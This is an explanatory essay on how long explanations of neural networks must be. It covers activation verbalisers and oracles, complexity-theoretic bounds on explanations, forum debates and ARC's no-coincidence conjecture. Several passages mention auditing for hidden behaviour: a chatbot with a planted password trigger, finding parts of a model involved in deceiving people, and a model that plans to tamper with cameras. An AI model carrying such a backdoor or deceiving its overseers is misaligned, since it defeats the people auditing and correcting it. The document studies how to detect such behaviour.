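The explanations got shorter partly through terser wording, though the researcher couldn't say how much. A text that is 28 percent shorter may therefore not contain 28 percent less information. The explanations were still getting shorter when training stopped.

These results can be reconciled with the large loss that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they cut explanations to two or three sentences. They made the cuts after training, with a summariser that had no information about which words the reconstructor relied on. With a penalty during training, the verbaliser can learn which words to keep, and the reconstructor can adapt to the shorter style.

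The shortest explanations were useless to a human reader. Under the heaviest penalty, they usually repeated the last few words of the passage, or only the final token. This helps the reconstructor efficiently, but anyone with the passage can already see how it ends. The shortest text that achieves a given FVE can therefore be very different from the shortest text that gives an auditor new information.

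An auditor also has to read about many states. At 130 tokens per state, explaining every token of a 1,000-token conversation would take 130,000 tokens for just one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider explaining every token impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations to find out which positions are worth explaining. On three of their four datasets, explaining 5 percent of the positions was nearly as likely to reveal the threat they were looking for as explaining all of them. They could choose these positions well using only the structure of the conversation, such as whether a token was in the user's message or the model's reply.

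Bazzani and Mossing averaged the states over a stretch of text and explained the average. This worked well for finding places where a model had made up a result, because the evidence was spread over the whole invented passage. It worked badly for finding a secret word, because the evidence was mainly at the start of the reply and faded as the average included more tokens.

### Asking questions instead

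In 2025, Anthropic described activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's internal states. The researchers insert one or more states into the oracle's prompt and add a question such as "What is the secret word?" They train the oracle on questions whose answers they know: what instructions the other model had, whether a text is positive in tone, and which words came before or after the state.

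An oracle's answers can be very short because the question determines what they are about. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, however large the model is. The verbaliser gets no question, so it has to cover whatever matters for reconstruction. But an auditor using an oracle has to know what to ask, and Anthropic warns that oracles won't reveal everything a state contains.

A question can also lead an oracle to a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes in phrasing moved their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable. An unprompted mention of Russian in an autoencoder's text is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Is the user Russian?"

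An oracle may also work out an answer that the original model never reached. In Anthropic's example, a model represents several clues about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to predict nationality might combine the clues itself and report that the model thinks the user is Irish.

Oracles didn't solve the problem of nearly true accounts either. When Denamganaï replaced the autoencoder's explanation with an oracle's answer to one general question, the judge scored 19 percent, still far below its score with the conversation itself. The oracle might have done better with specific questions, but the test was meant for an auditor who doesn't know in advance which details matter.

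### Anything the passage didn't reveal?

An explanation can be true without giving the auditor new information. The reconstructor in the Qwen2.5-7B replication reached an FVE of 0.61 from Claude's normal summaries, even though Claude had never seen the states. Another reconstructor, given the last 64 tokens of the passage, reached 0.81, higher than any of the published autoencoders. Much of what these scores measure is therefore available to anyone who has the passage.

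*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two earlier methods for describing states provide privileged information, meaning information that people can get only by looking inside the model. Patchscopes inserts a state into a second copy of the model without further training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the second copy to answer questions about states. The paper compares both methods with a model that sees only the original text and the question, such as which currency a country uses.

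| Average accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

Looking at the states gave no advantage on average, so success on these questions isn't evidence that a method reveals anything about the model. Li and colleagues then created cases where the model that wrote the descriptions had information that the original model lacked. The descriptions often contained the describing model's information instead of the original model's.

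This study came before natural language autoencoders, which have since passed some tests in ways that the text alone can't explain. For example, Torrielli and colleagues used them to recover secret words.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, it was more accurate when it saw explanations of a few of its own states than when it saw the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was already in the text. In terms of usable information, the explanations put it into a form that Qwen could use.

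Longer training didn't always increase this advantage. Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a silent calculation rose early in training, then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details in the text that are useful to an auditor with ones more useful for reconstruction.

Some questions can't be answered from the passage. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then repeated the questions without the hint to see whether it had caused their answers. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the internal state. The autoencoders' explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could recover little of what the probe detected.

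## Is a complete explanation as long as the model itself?

A text about one internal state can be short partly because it leaves out almost everything about the model. A complete explanation would let a reader work out what the model does with any input. In the 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any less faithful explanation is sometimes wrong, as when it agrees with the model in only 90 percent of cases. Rudin concluded that people should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to understand directly.

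Two programs can behave identically and have very different lengths. A network might use 100,000 constants to add pairs of two-digit numbers, but "it adds them" would predict every answer. The minimum length of a complete explanation therefore depends on how much one could shorten the model without changing its behaviour.

### What zero error requires

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates f. K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of f, here means the length of the shortest program that gives f's output for every input. The paper's theorem is that an explanation with zero error needs a complexity of at least K(f), and that K(f) is enough.

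The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose g agrees with f on every input. Then the shortest program for g also computes f.
2. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, so K(f) ≤ K(g).
3. Any explanation with K(g) < K(f) must therefore disagree with f on at least one input.

In the other direction, the shortest program for f is itself an explanation with zero error.

The theorem nearly restates the definition. Rao takes it to mean that no representation simpler than the model can explain it perfectly. That is true if "the model" means the shortest equivalent program, but not if it means the actual network. The size of the network's file is only an upper limit on the length of that program, K(f). For Qwen2.5-7B, K(f) is at most about 112 billion bits plus the length of a short program to do the arithmetic, and the theorem doesn't rule out a value a thousand times smaller.

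As with the natural language autoencoders, the length of a recipe for rerunning the training is in principle another upper limit on K(f), and for some networks it is much smaller than the file. AlphaZero generated its training data by playing itself, so the recipe needs only the training program, the rules of chess and the random seeds. If those take 10 million bits, K(f) is at most about 10 million bits, however many constants the network has. The recipe would be a poor explanation, though, because a reader would have to repeat the whole training run before predicting a single move.

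The same trick doesn't shorten a language model, because the recipe has to include the training text. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per constant, and many recent models use far more. At 3.7 bits per token, 20 tokens take 74 bits, while the constant itself takes 16. This makes the recipe longer than the model. The model file is still the best readily available upper limit on K(f), and nobody knows how far below that limit K(f) lies.

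### How wrong is a shorter explanation?

An explanation shorter than K(f) must be wrong on some inputs, and its users will want to know how often and by how much. Rao measures error in two ways. Worst-case error is the largest mistake on any possible input. Expected error is the average mistake, weighted by how often each input occurs.

Rao claims in a lemma that any explanation simpler than K(f) must have both kinds of error above zero. This is right for worst-case error, because only finitely many programs are shorter than K(f) and each differs from f somewhere, so even the closest one is off by some fixed amount.

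The lemma fails for expected error if the inputs on which f and g differ never occur. Suppose a chatbot returns an entry from a random million-bit table when a request starts with a certain 100-character password, and refuses every other request. K(f) is about a million bits, because a program for f has to contain the table. If nobody types the password, the explanation "it refuses everything" has an expected error of zero.

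To handle this case, the proof replaces f with a simpler function that agrees with it on the inputs that occur, then treats the replacement as a way to get a shorter program for f. But recovering f from the replacement requires adding the missing outputs, which here are the million-bit table.

Nearly all of a language model's possible inputs never occur. With Qwen's vocabulary, there are more than 10^5,000 different inputs of 1,000 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. An explanation that ignored the inputs that never occur could in principle be much shorter than K(f) and still be right on every input anyone tried. This is little help to an auditor looking for a password, because whoever planted the password can make that input occur.

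Rao's bound is weak even for worst-case error. It equals the smallest possible change to a single output, which for a model that answers yes or no means at least one wrong answer. If outputs can be any real numbers, that change can be arbitrarily small, so the bound is zero.

The gap in length doesn't determine the gap in accuracy either. A model with 2^100 possible inputs might follow a simple rule, apart from a million exceptions scattered at random. Each exception takes about 81 bits to list, so K(f) is more than 81 million bits. An explanation that leaves out the list is perhaps one sentence long and is wrong on about one input in 10^24.

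At the other extreme, a model may follow no rule at all. Rao considers a function that gives a random yes or no to each of the 2^n possible inputs of n bits. A complete explanation of this function is a table of 2^n answers. Rao states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, by about n bits, will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs.

This can't be right, because someone could write down the answers for slightly more than half of the inputs and guess "no" for the rest. About half of the guesses would be correct, so the explanation would be wrong on less than a quarter of the inputs. The proof adds up the chances that each short program happens to match f well, which works only up to about 18 percent of the table's length because there are too many longer programs. For a random function, an explanation less than a sixth as long as the table is still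 almost certainly wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs.

A trained model lies somewhere between the rule with exceptions and the random table. Complexity alone doesn't determine where, because both functions can have the same K(f).

Rao also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. The gap theorem alone doesn't support this, because it allows an error rate of one wrong answer in 10^24, which is negligible by most standards.

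### Smooth functions

Most functions that people want to explain have some regularity. Rao gives bounds for one kind, L-Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. The input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1.

One way to describe such a function is to divide the input space into a grid and record the output at the centre of each cell. With m cells along each side, the error is at most L√d/(2m). Keeping the error below δ requires roughly (L/δ)^d cells if we treat d as fixed, with about log(L/δ) bits for each. The number of cells grows exponentially with d.

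That is an upper bound, which shows how much text is enough. Showing that high-dimensional models are hard to explain requires a lower bound. Rao states that every explanation with a complexity of k bits has a worst-case error of at least about L × 2^(−k/d).

The bound fails for a function that always outputs 0, which satisfies the smoothness condition for every L and can be computed with no error by a program of a few bits. The proof assumes that f varies as much as L allows and that a short program can produce only a limited number of different outputs. But a short program that adds up its inputs has infinitely many possible outputs. Even if the bound were true, it would require only about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, which grows in proportion to d, not exponentially.

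A counting argument shows that the hardest functions need explanations whose length grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. If L = 1 and the allowed error is below 0.1, we can divide the space into 5^d cells with sides of 0.2 and put a bump of height 0.1 in each, pointing up or down. This gives 2^(5^d) functions. Any two of them differ by 0.2 somewhere, so no explanation can be within the allowed error of both. There are fewer than 2^(5^d) programs shorter than 5^d bits, so at least one of the functions needs an explanation of at least 5^d bits.

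| Numbers in the input | Values in the grid description | Bits needed for the hardest bump function | Bits required by the stated lower bound, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | at least 25 | about 7 |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | at least 9.8 million | about 33 |
| 20 | 1.7 × 10^27 | at least 9.5 × 10^13 | about 66 |

Description length grows exponentially with d for the worst smooth functions, but smoothness alone doesn't show that a given model is one of them. A constant function is also smooth, and it takes only a few bits to describe for any d. Training selects functions that predict text or recognise images, and there is no reason to expect those to look like bumps pointing up and down at random.

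### Perplexity plus explanation

Language models don't compute a single output for each input. They assign a probability to each possible reply and pick one at random. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove an inequality for models of this kind that also takes account of how well the model performs. In bits, it is:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

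- Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to reply y after input x. The first term is therefore the number of bits that y takes in a code built from the model's own probabilities. Its average over real inputs and replies is the expected log perplexity, a standard measure of performance. Lower is better.
- E is the length of a completely faithful explanation of what the model does with input x. It equals the number of characters times the bits per character, which is 7 for plain English letters and punctuation.
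- The term 2 log₂(E + 1) is small. For an explanation of a million bits, it is 40 bits.
- C(y|x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of the reply given the input. (They use the "plain" version, which differs slightly from the usual K.)
- The constant c depends on the programming language and on how people agree to read explanations, but not on the model, the input or the reply.

Averaging every term over real-world inputs and replies gives the main theorem: the expected log perplexity plus the length of the explanation is at least the expected complexity of replies given inputs, up to the logarithmic term and the constant.

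An explanation is "completely faithful" here if a program can use it to compute the probability of any reply to any desired accuracy. Suzuki and Wang fix this program, called an interpretation rule, in advance. If they had required only that each model have a different explanation, people could have numbered the models and called the numbers explanations.

The inequality follows from imagining that one person sends a reply to another:

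1. The sender and the receiver both have the input x, but only the sender has the reply y.
2. The sender transmits the explanation. To show where it ends, the sender first states its length, which costs about 2 log₂ E bits.
3. The receiver applies the interpretation rule, gets the model's probabilities and builds the corresponding code.
4. The sender transmits y in that code, using about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits.
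5. The whole message, together with fixed instructions for decoding it, is a program that outputs y when given x. It can't be shorter than the shortest such program, which has length C(y|x).

As with a codebook, a better model shortens the message in step 4, but describing the model in step 2 adds to the total length.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things can't all be true at once: the environment is complex, the model performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and its explanation is completely faithful. They treat shortness as necessary for interpretability because people can't read or remember a text of unlimited length. A long but repetitive text is no exception, because a short program could generate it. In most applications, people can't simplify the environment and don't want a worse model, so Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and designing AI governance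 on the assumption that explanations are always incomplete.

### How strong can the bound be?

The inequality doesn't include the size of the model. Only the term C(y|x) can force the explanation to be long, and it can't be much larger than the reply y, because the program "print y" outputs y.

Suppose Qwen2.5-7B writes a reply of 500 tokens. At 17.2 bits per token, the reply has at most 8,600 bits. If the model predicts such replies well, at 3.7 bits per token, the first term is 1,850 bits. Ignoring the constant, the inequality then sets a minimum explanation length of at most about 6,700 bits, which is fewer than 1,000 characters, or roughly a long paragraph. This limit would be the same for a model a thousand times as large. For a yes-or-no question, the minimum is essentially zero.

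A long, unpredictable reply can also have a short explanation. If the right reply is a sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses, C(y|x) and the log perplexity of a perfect model are both about 1,000 bits, so the explanation can be a single line stating that every sequence is equally likely. The bound implies a long explanation only when the reply is hard to describe and the model still predicts it well. Suzuki and Wang point out that C(y|x) and log perplexity can be far apart. For example, a question might have one correct answer of 1,000 random bits. A perfect model gives that answer with certainty, so its log perplexity is zero, and the explanation has to contain the 1,000 bits.

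Treating many questions as one long input gives a much stronger bound. Suppose that a model, given a list of a million people's names, replies with the correct list of their birthdays with near certainty. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits to specify, and a name usually gives no information about it. By the same proof, a complete explanation of the model must be at least about 8.5 million bits, or 1.2 million characters, long.

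A complete explanation must contain everything unpredictable that the model has memorised. If larger models memorise more, their complete explanations have to be longer. But most of the extra detail would not interest someone who wants to know how the model works. The summary "The model has memorised the birthdays of a million people" leaves out nearly all of the 8.5 million bits needed to list them, but it includes most of what matters to that reader.

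Suzuki and Wang note that their theorem can also cover internal states if they are counted as part of the output. This raises the upper bound, since Qwen's 28 layers produce about 1.6 million bits of internal state per token, compared with 17.2 bits for the token itself. An explanation faithful to the internal states might therefore need to be much longer than one faithful only to behaviour.

The constant c can't be ignored, because it includes the length of the interpretation rule. If the rule contained a complete copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the words "it's Qwen" would be a completely faithful explanation. The inequality would still hold, but c would be about 112 billion bits, so the inequality would set no meaningful minimum length for the explanation.

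Nobody can calculate C(y|x) for a real environment either, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. They instead hypothesize that if a short program could write good text, somebody might have found it before large language models. That nobody did is suggestive, but a short program could exist that people are unable to find.

### What both theorems leave out

Both theorems are about complete explanations. Rao's bounds on approximate explanations are weak. Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work, although they regard explaining only the important parts of a model as the natural way to resolve the conflict.

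One behaviour of a model is a different function from the whole model and has its own complexity. Whether a model ever replies in French can be stated in one bit. The rule for when it does so might be "when the user writes in French", which could be exactly right even if the model's full behaviour takes billions of bits to describe. The rule could also be very long, if the model switches languages for thousands of unrelated reasons. The length of an explanation of the whole model is at best an upper limit on the length of an explanation of one behaviour.

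Neither theorem limits running time, so a reader who has little of it may need a much longer text than the theorems require.

### A ten-terabyte manual

Some researchers expect a complete explanation to be about as long as the model's file, though the theorems don't show that it has to be. *Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024) sets out a plan for breaking networks into parts with short descriptions. Sharkey notes that reading out all the constants wouldn't satisfy anyone who asked for an explanation, so the plan is to find the best trade-off between accuracy and length.

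In the online discussion of *Sparsify*, a commenter whom another participant calls Ryan suggested that a full explanation of a network's behaviour probably can't be much shorter than the network. By this estimate, a 10-terabyte model, with 5 trillion constants at 16 bits each, would need a manual of about 10 terabytes, or around 10 million books as long as *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten it by a factor of 100, to 100,000 books. It might also be possible to store the manual in a form that lets people generate the relevant pages when they have a question.

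One respondent accepted the estimate but questioned whether people need to read the whole explanation. AI systems could do most of the reading, and the accuracy needed depends on the purpose. Checking a model for deception might only require finding the parts involved in deceiving people and detecting when they are active, which the respondent suggested could mean explaining 0.0001 percent of the network. Methods that have to keep working while a model is trained against them might require explaining more than 99.99 percent.

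Under the first estimate, the manual is 10 million books long, so 0.0001 percent of it is 10 books, which one person could read. But the percentage is a guess, and the auditor first has to find those 10 books among the 10 million. If the parts of the model involved in deception also do other things, or depend on parts elsewhere, the relevant pages may not be in separate books. The first commenter agreed that AI help was plausible and probably necessary, and only wanted researchers to accept that a "short" description could still be enormous.

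The 10-terabyte estimate includes some bits that don't affect the network's behaviour. In one common type of network, for example, doubling all the constants that lead into a unit and halving all those that lead out of it leaves the behaviour unchanged. But for a unit with 1,000 constants on each side, this makes only one constant in 2,000 redundant.

Another commenter, addressed as Erik, agreed with the first about the length but thought the shortest program with the same performance is probably far more efficient than a neural network and looks nothing like one. Researchers train networks because they can't search for such programs directly, and Erik saw no reason why breaking a network into parts would bring them much closer to finding one. Erik added that anyone willing to accept worse performance could get a shorter description by training a smaller model.

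A reply to Erik proposed measuring the length of a description of what the network does with a collection of texts, since this is what people want to understand. A record of this is much longer than the network, but a new text adds little to the description if it only combines parts that researchers have already described. A smaller network with the same performance would do much the same things with the texts, so shrinking the network wouldn't shorten the description. Erik wasn't convinced that anyone had defined "parts" or their lengths well enough to test the idea.

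### The blueprint of a car

Interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argues in a series of posts, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that the trade-off between length and accuracy is a distraction for now. Bushnaq doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar would need only a basic account of the combustion engine, not a blueprint of every plate and cable. For GPT-4, the equivalent would be a sketch of a talking program that someone could write by hand.

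In another post, Bushnaq guesses that much of GPT-4 is stored facts and memorised sequences of two or three words. Researchers would have to find out how the model stores them, but could ignore most of them after looking at a few examples. This fits the birthday calculation. The part of a complete explanation that must be long may be mostly a list, and what puzzles people may be in the rest of the explanation.

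One commenter suggested that language models might not have a few key mechanisms that a sketch could capture, and that answering a question like "how does GPT-4 talk?" might require accurate explanations of arbitrary parts of the model. One of the TinyStories models, which write simple children's stories, has a single layer and 21 million parameters, or about 42 megabytes. Someone guessed that turning a model of roughly this size into ordinary program code would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled rules. If so, a complete explanation would be about as long as the model, or longer, even for a model this simple.

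Jason Gross is the guest on AXRP's *40* (2025), a podcast episode about judging interpretability by whether it helps people prove things about models. In a reply to Bushnaq in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, Gross objected to starting from the blueprint and called the number of constants "the wrong 'length'". Gross argued that the right starting point is the trace of the network running on every text in its training data, and that understanding comes from compressing that trace.

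A trace of every step a model computes over its training data is far longer than the list of its parameters. A model like Qwen2.5-7B does about 14 billion operations per token. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the trace has about 2 × 10^21 steps. At 16 bits per step, it is nearly 300 billion times as long as the parameter list.

But anyone who downloads Qwen2.5-7B already has a complete blueprint and still can't explain what the model does. A shorter blueprint wouldn't necessarily help, as the recipe for AlphaZero shows. Gross thinks a frame-by-frame description of the car's motion would eventually convince the scholar that it can move, once the scholar accepted that sparks ignite petrol. The remaining difficulty would be that the description is too long for one person to keep in mind. So the argument that the model's outputs follow from its constants has to become shorter. The length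 of that argument is a justification length, and it can depend on how much computing the model does as well as on how large it is.

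## Does a longer computation need a longer explanation?

A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n sets a total to 0, adds each number in turn and outputs the result. Raising n from 1,000 to 1 trillion adds nine digits to the program but makes it take a billion times as long to run. A trace of the run, with one line for each addition, grows from a thousand lines to a trillion.

Anyone who doubts the output could check the trace line by line, but a loop invariant gives a much shorter justification. This is a statement that is true before a loop starts and stays true after every pass through it. Here, the statement is that the total after k passes is k(k + 1)/2:

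- Before the first pass, k is 0 and so is the total.
- If the total is k(k + 1)/2, the next pass adds k + 1, which makes it (k + 1)(k + 2)/2.

The output is therefore n(n + 1)/2, or 500,000,500,000 when n is a million. The argument is the same length for every n, apart from the digits needed to write n.

Iterated hashing seems to have no such shortcut. A hash function scrambles any input into a string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Suppose a program hashes a word, hashes the result, and repeats this a billion times. The only known way to get the last value is to compute all the earlier ones. The obvious way to justify the last value is to list all billion values, which takes 32 gigabytes.

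The list can be shorter if the reader computes more of the values. A reader who has only every thousandth value, or 32 megabytes, can compute the ones in between, while a reader who has only the program has to redo the whole computation. Checking takes a billion hashes in every case, although a list lets many readers divide them up. The length of a justification therefore means little without a limit on the reader's computing time.

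The length of the explanation also depends on the claim it supports. One line is enough to show that the last value is 256 bits long, because every value is. Only a claim about what those bits are seems to need the trace.

### Depth and irreducibility

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure of the work that goes into an object. In a simple version of the definition, an object's depth is the running time of the fastest program that outputs it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest program that outputs it. We choose the allowance s, which keeps a saving of one or two bits in program length from changing the depth drastically.

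| Object (256 million bits each) | Shortest program | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| All ones | a few words | low: it only has to print |
| Fair coin tosses | about as long as the object | low: it only has to print |
| Every thousandth value in the chain of a billion hashes | a few thousand bits, as far as anyone knows | high: it has to compute a billion hashes |

Logical depth is a running time, so it doesn't measure the length of an explanation. The last hash on its own is shallow, since a program can print its 256 bits straight away. But showing that those bits end the chain seems to take the whole computation.

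Computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, is a property of a process rather than its output. A process is irreducible if no method finds its state after n steps with much less work than running all n steps. Adding up the numbers from 1 to n is reducible, because the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the total directly. The hash chain looks irreducible, but nobody has proved that it is.

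A proof that the chain has no shortcut would be a major result. The chain needs only 256 bits of memory for the current value and 30 for a counter. Proving that a process like this has no shortcut for strings of every length would also prove that some problems need far more time than memory, which nobody has proved either.

### What complexity theory proves

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. It treats an explanation as a certificate, which is a text that lets a reader check that the answer to a question is yes. Two classes of problem matter here:

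- **NP:** every yes-answer has a certificate that is short and quick to check. "Short" and "quick" mean that the length and the number of steps are at most some fixed power of the input size, such as n³.
- **PSPACE:** a program can find the answer using an amount of memory that is at most a fixed power of the input size. It may take exponentially long, since a program with 100 bits of memory can pass through 2^100 states before it repeats one.

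Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a program can try all the short certificates one after another, reusing the same memory. If every yes-answer to a PSPACE problem had a short, quickly checkable explanation, NP would equal PSPACE. Most complexity theorists think the two are different, but no one has proved it.

The board game Hex shows why they think so. Two players take turns placing stones and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Deciding who wins from a given position is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. To show that White wins, one can list White's reply to everything Black might do, but if Black has ten choices at each of ten turns, the list covers 10 billion games. Some positions have a much shorter argument. For example, two white stones may have two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them, so whichever one Black takes, White takes the other.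 If every winning position had a short argument of some kind, NP would equal PSPACE. (This applies to a fixed text, and a reader who can question a powerful prover at random can check such answers quickly.)

For some larger problems, theorists have proved that short certificates don't exist. The nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, from the 1970s, concerns two limits on checking time, t(n) and T(n). If t(n + 1) becomes negligible compared with T(n) as n grows, some problem has certificates that a reader can check in T(n) steps, but none that a reader can check in t(n) steps. For example, if T(n) = 2^n, t(n) can be any fixed power of n.

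One such problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour a network's nodes so that linked nodes always differ. The network has 2^n nodes, and a small circuit describes it by computing whether two given nodes are linked. The obvious certificate is a list of the nodes' colours, which takes about 1.6 × 2^n bits, or 2 × 10^30 bits when n is 100. This problem is as hard as any with certificates of exponential length, so by the theorem, no system of short, quickly checkable certificates can cover every colourable network.

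A particular network may still have a short explanation, such as "colour each node by its number's remainder after division by 3, because links only join consecutive numbers". The theorem also assumes a limit on checking time. If the reader can spend exponential time checking a short text, nobody has ruled out short certificates for all these networks.

Results like these are about how length grows over infinitely many inputs, so they don't give a minimum length for explaining one run of one model.

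### What changed in 2026

AI systems settled many open problems in 2026. But P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, was still open on 28 November, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Whether NP equals PSPACE also appears to be open.

Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. It held that any method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

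A 3-SAT problem with a solution already had a short certificate, the n variable settings that solve it. If there is no solution, the trace of a complete search is one way to justify that answer, so a faster search gives a shorter justification. The refutation therefore lowers the known upper limit on how long that justification must be. This has no practical effect, because Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables.

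Other 2026 results show that a long search or a long first proof reveals little about the length of the shortest possible proof. After mathematicians had searched for decades, OpenAI's model proved in eight pages that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had held up number theorists, don't exist. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Bill Banks then wrote a detailed 19-page account for other readers, after which Bryce Kerr shortened the proof to six pages and Ben Green to five.

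Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes a similar case, the question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four colours aren't enough, using a network of 1,581 points, which Jaan Parts later reduced to 509. When OpenAI announced that five colours aren't enough either, Gasarch assumed it had found a larger network, but the proof took an entirely different approach. The length of a known justification is only an upper limit on the length needed, and it can be hard to tell whether a much shorter one exists.

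### Can explanations be smaller than models?

Neural networks may be easier to explain than the hardest problems in PSPACE, because training finds them and people can run them in practice. Christiano developed this idea in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*

Suppose a model often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. ARC wants an explanation specific enough to distinguish a model that predicts a person will stand there from one that predicts somebody will tamper with the camera. A program would check the explanation, so people wouldn't have to be able to read it. ARC was still working on the formal definition of "explanation" that the program would use.

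The simplest hope was that an explanation need be no larger than the model it explains. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so an explanation of why "happy" and "smile" go together in its output should need no more than that. No person could understand such an explanation, but researchers could search for it while they train the model. If training changes the model in small steps, each step should require an equally small change to the explanation.

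Christiano then gave a counterexample from the Game of Life. The game's rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the only explanation for some regularity in the grid might be the behaviour of a particular pattern of 250 cells. As with the direct translator, storing the pattern can take more bits than writing down the rules.

The solution is to compare computing time instead of length. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Suppose activity in one place tends to precede activity in another because gliders travel between them. This happens often only if gliders often form by chance. Somebody trying random patterns should therefore find the glider in about as much computing time as the model spends simulating random cells before one appears.

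This might also work for large patterns, because a pattern too rare to find by guessing would also almost never arise by chance. A glider fits in a block of nine cells, so in a random grid with half the cells alive, a given block contains a particular glider about once in 512 tries. For a particular arrangement of 250 cells, the chance is about one in 10^75. If that arrangement appears often enough to matter, either the simulation must be enormous or some process in the game must build it, and in both cases the search can use the same process.

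Christiano conjectured from this that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. The glider argument supports the conjecture but does not prove it, and it assumes that the search can identify the right pattern when it reaches one. Christiano had neither a strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

If the first conjecture fails, a second, more basic one may fail too. It is that people could efficiently train a system to tell a model's plans that keep them safe from those that only tamper with the cameras, if they had perfect labels showing which were which. Christiano thought an argument for this would probably also show that explanations are findable. If the second conjecture is false, even perfect labels wouldn't be enough, and it would be hard to maintain that the model "knows" it is tampering.

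### No outrageous coincidences

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 3s made up 11 percent of the digits of π instead of 10 percent, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if it wasn't a proof. In 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

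The circuits are reversible (no two inputs give the same output), and they turn 3n bits into 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). We would therefore expect 2^n exceptions to P, and the probability that there are none is about e^(−2^n). For n = 10, we would expect about 1,000 exceptions, and the probability that there are none is about 10^(−445).

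Some circuits do have property P, for a clear reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is that there is always some such reason and that it is short. More exactly, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a text, and:

- for every circuit with property P, the checker accepts some text whose length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size;
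- for 99 percent of random circuits, the checker accepts no text at all.

ARC thinks the explanation can probably be much shorter than this requires, roughly in proportion to the circuit's size. A circuit has no loops, so its size is also the number of steps in one run. The explanation could then be about as long as the trace of a single run, while accounting for the circuit's behavior on all 2^(2n) relevant inputs. On this view, explanations can get longer as a model computes more per input, but they don't have to cover the inputs one by one.

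The 99 percent is essential because if the checker could never accept a circuit without property P, the text would be a proof that no exception exists. If every circuit with property P had a short proof of this kind, NP would equal coNP, meaning that there is always a short certificate when a problem has no solution. Most complexity theorists doubt this. ARC asks only for good evidence. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible structure. For an input that ends in n zeros, only the middle n bits affect whether the output also ends in n zeros. Each of their 2^n possible settings gives exceptions with probability 2^(−n), so the probability that none does is about 37 percent. The checker has to accept the fact that the first n bits are unchanged as a sufficient reason, even though most circuits like this don't have property P.

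Some coincidences need no explanation beyond chance. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, points out that 10 bits can specify any of about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1 percent chance of happening, about ten of them will happen. The principle applies only when a coincidence is much less likely than the length of its description would suggest.

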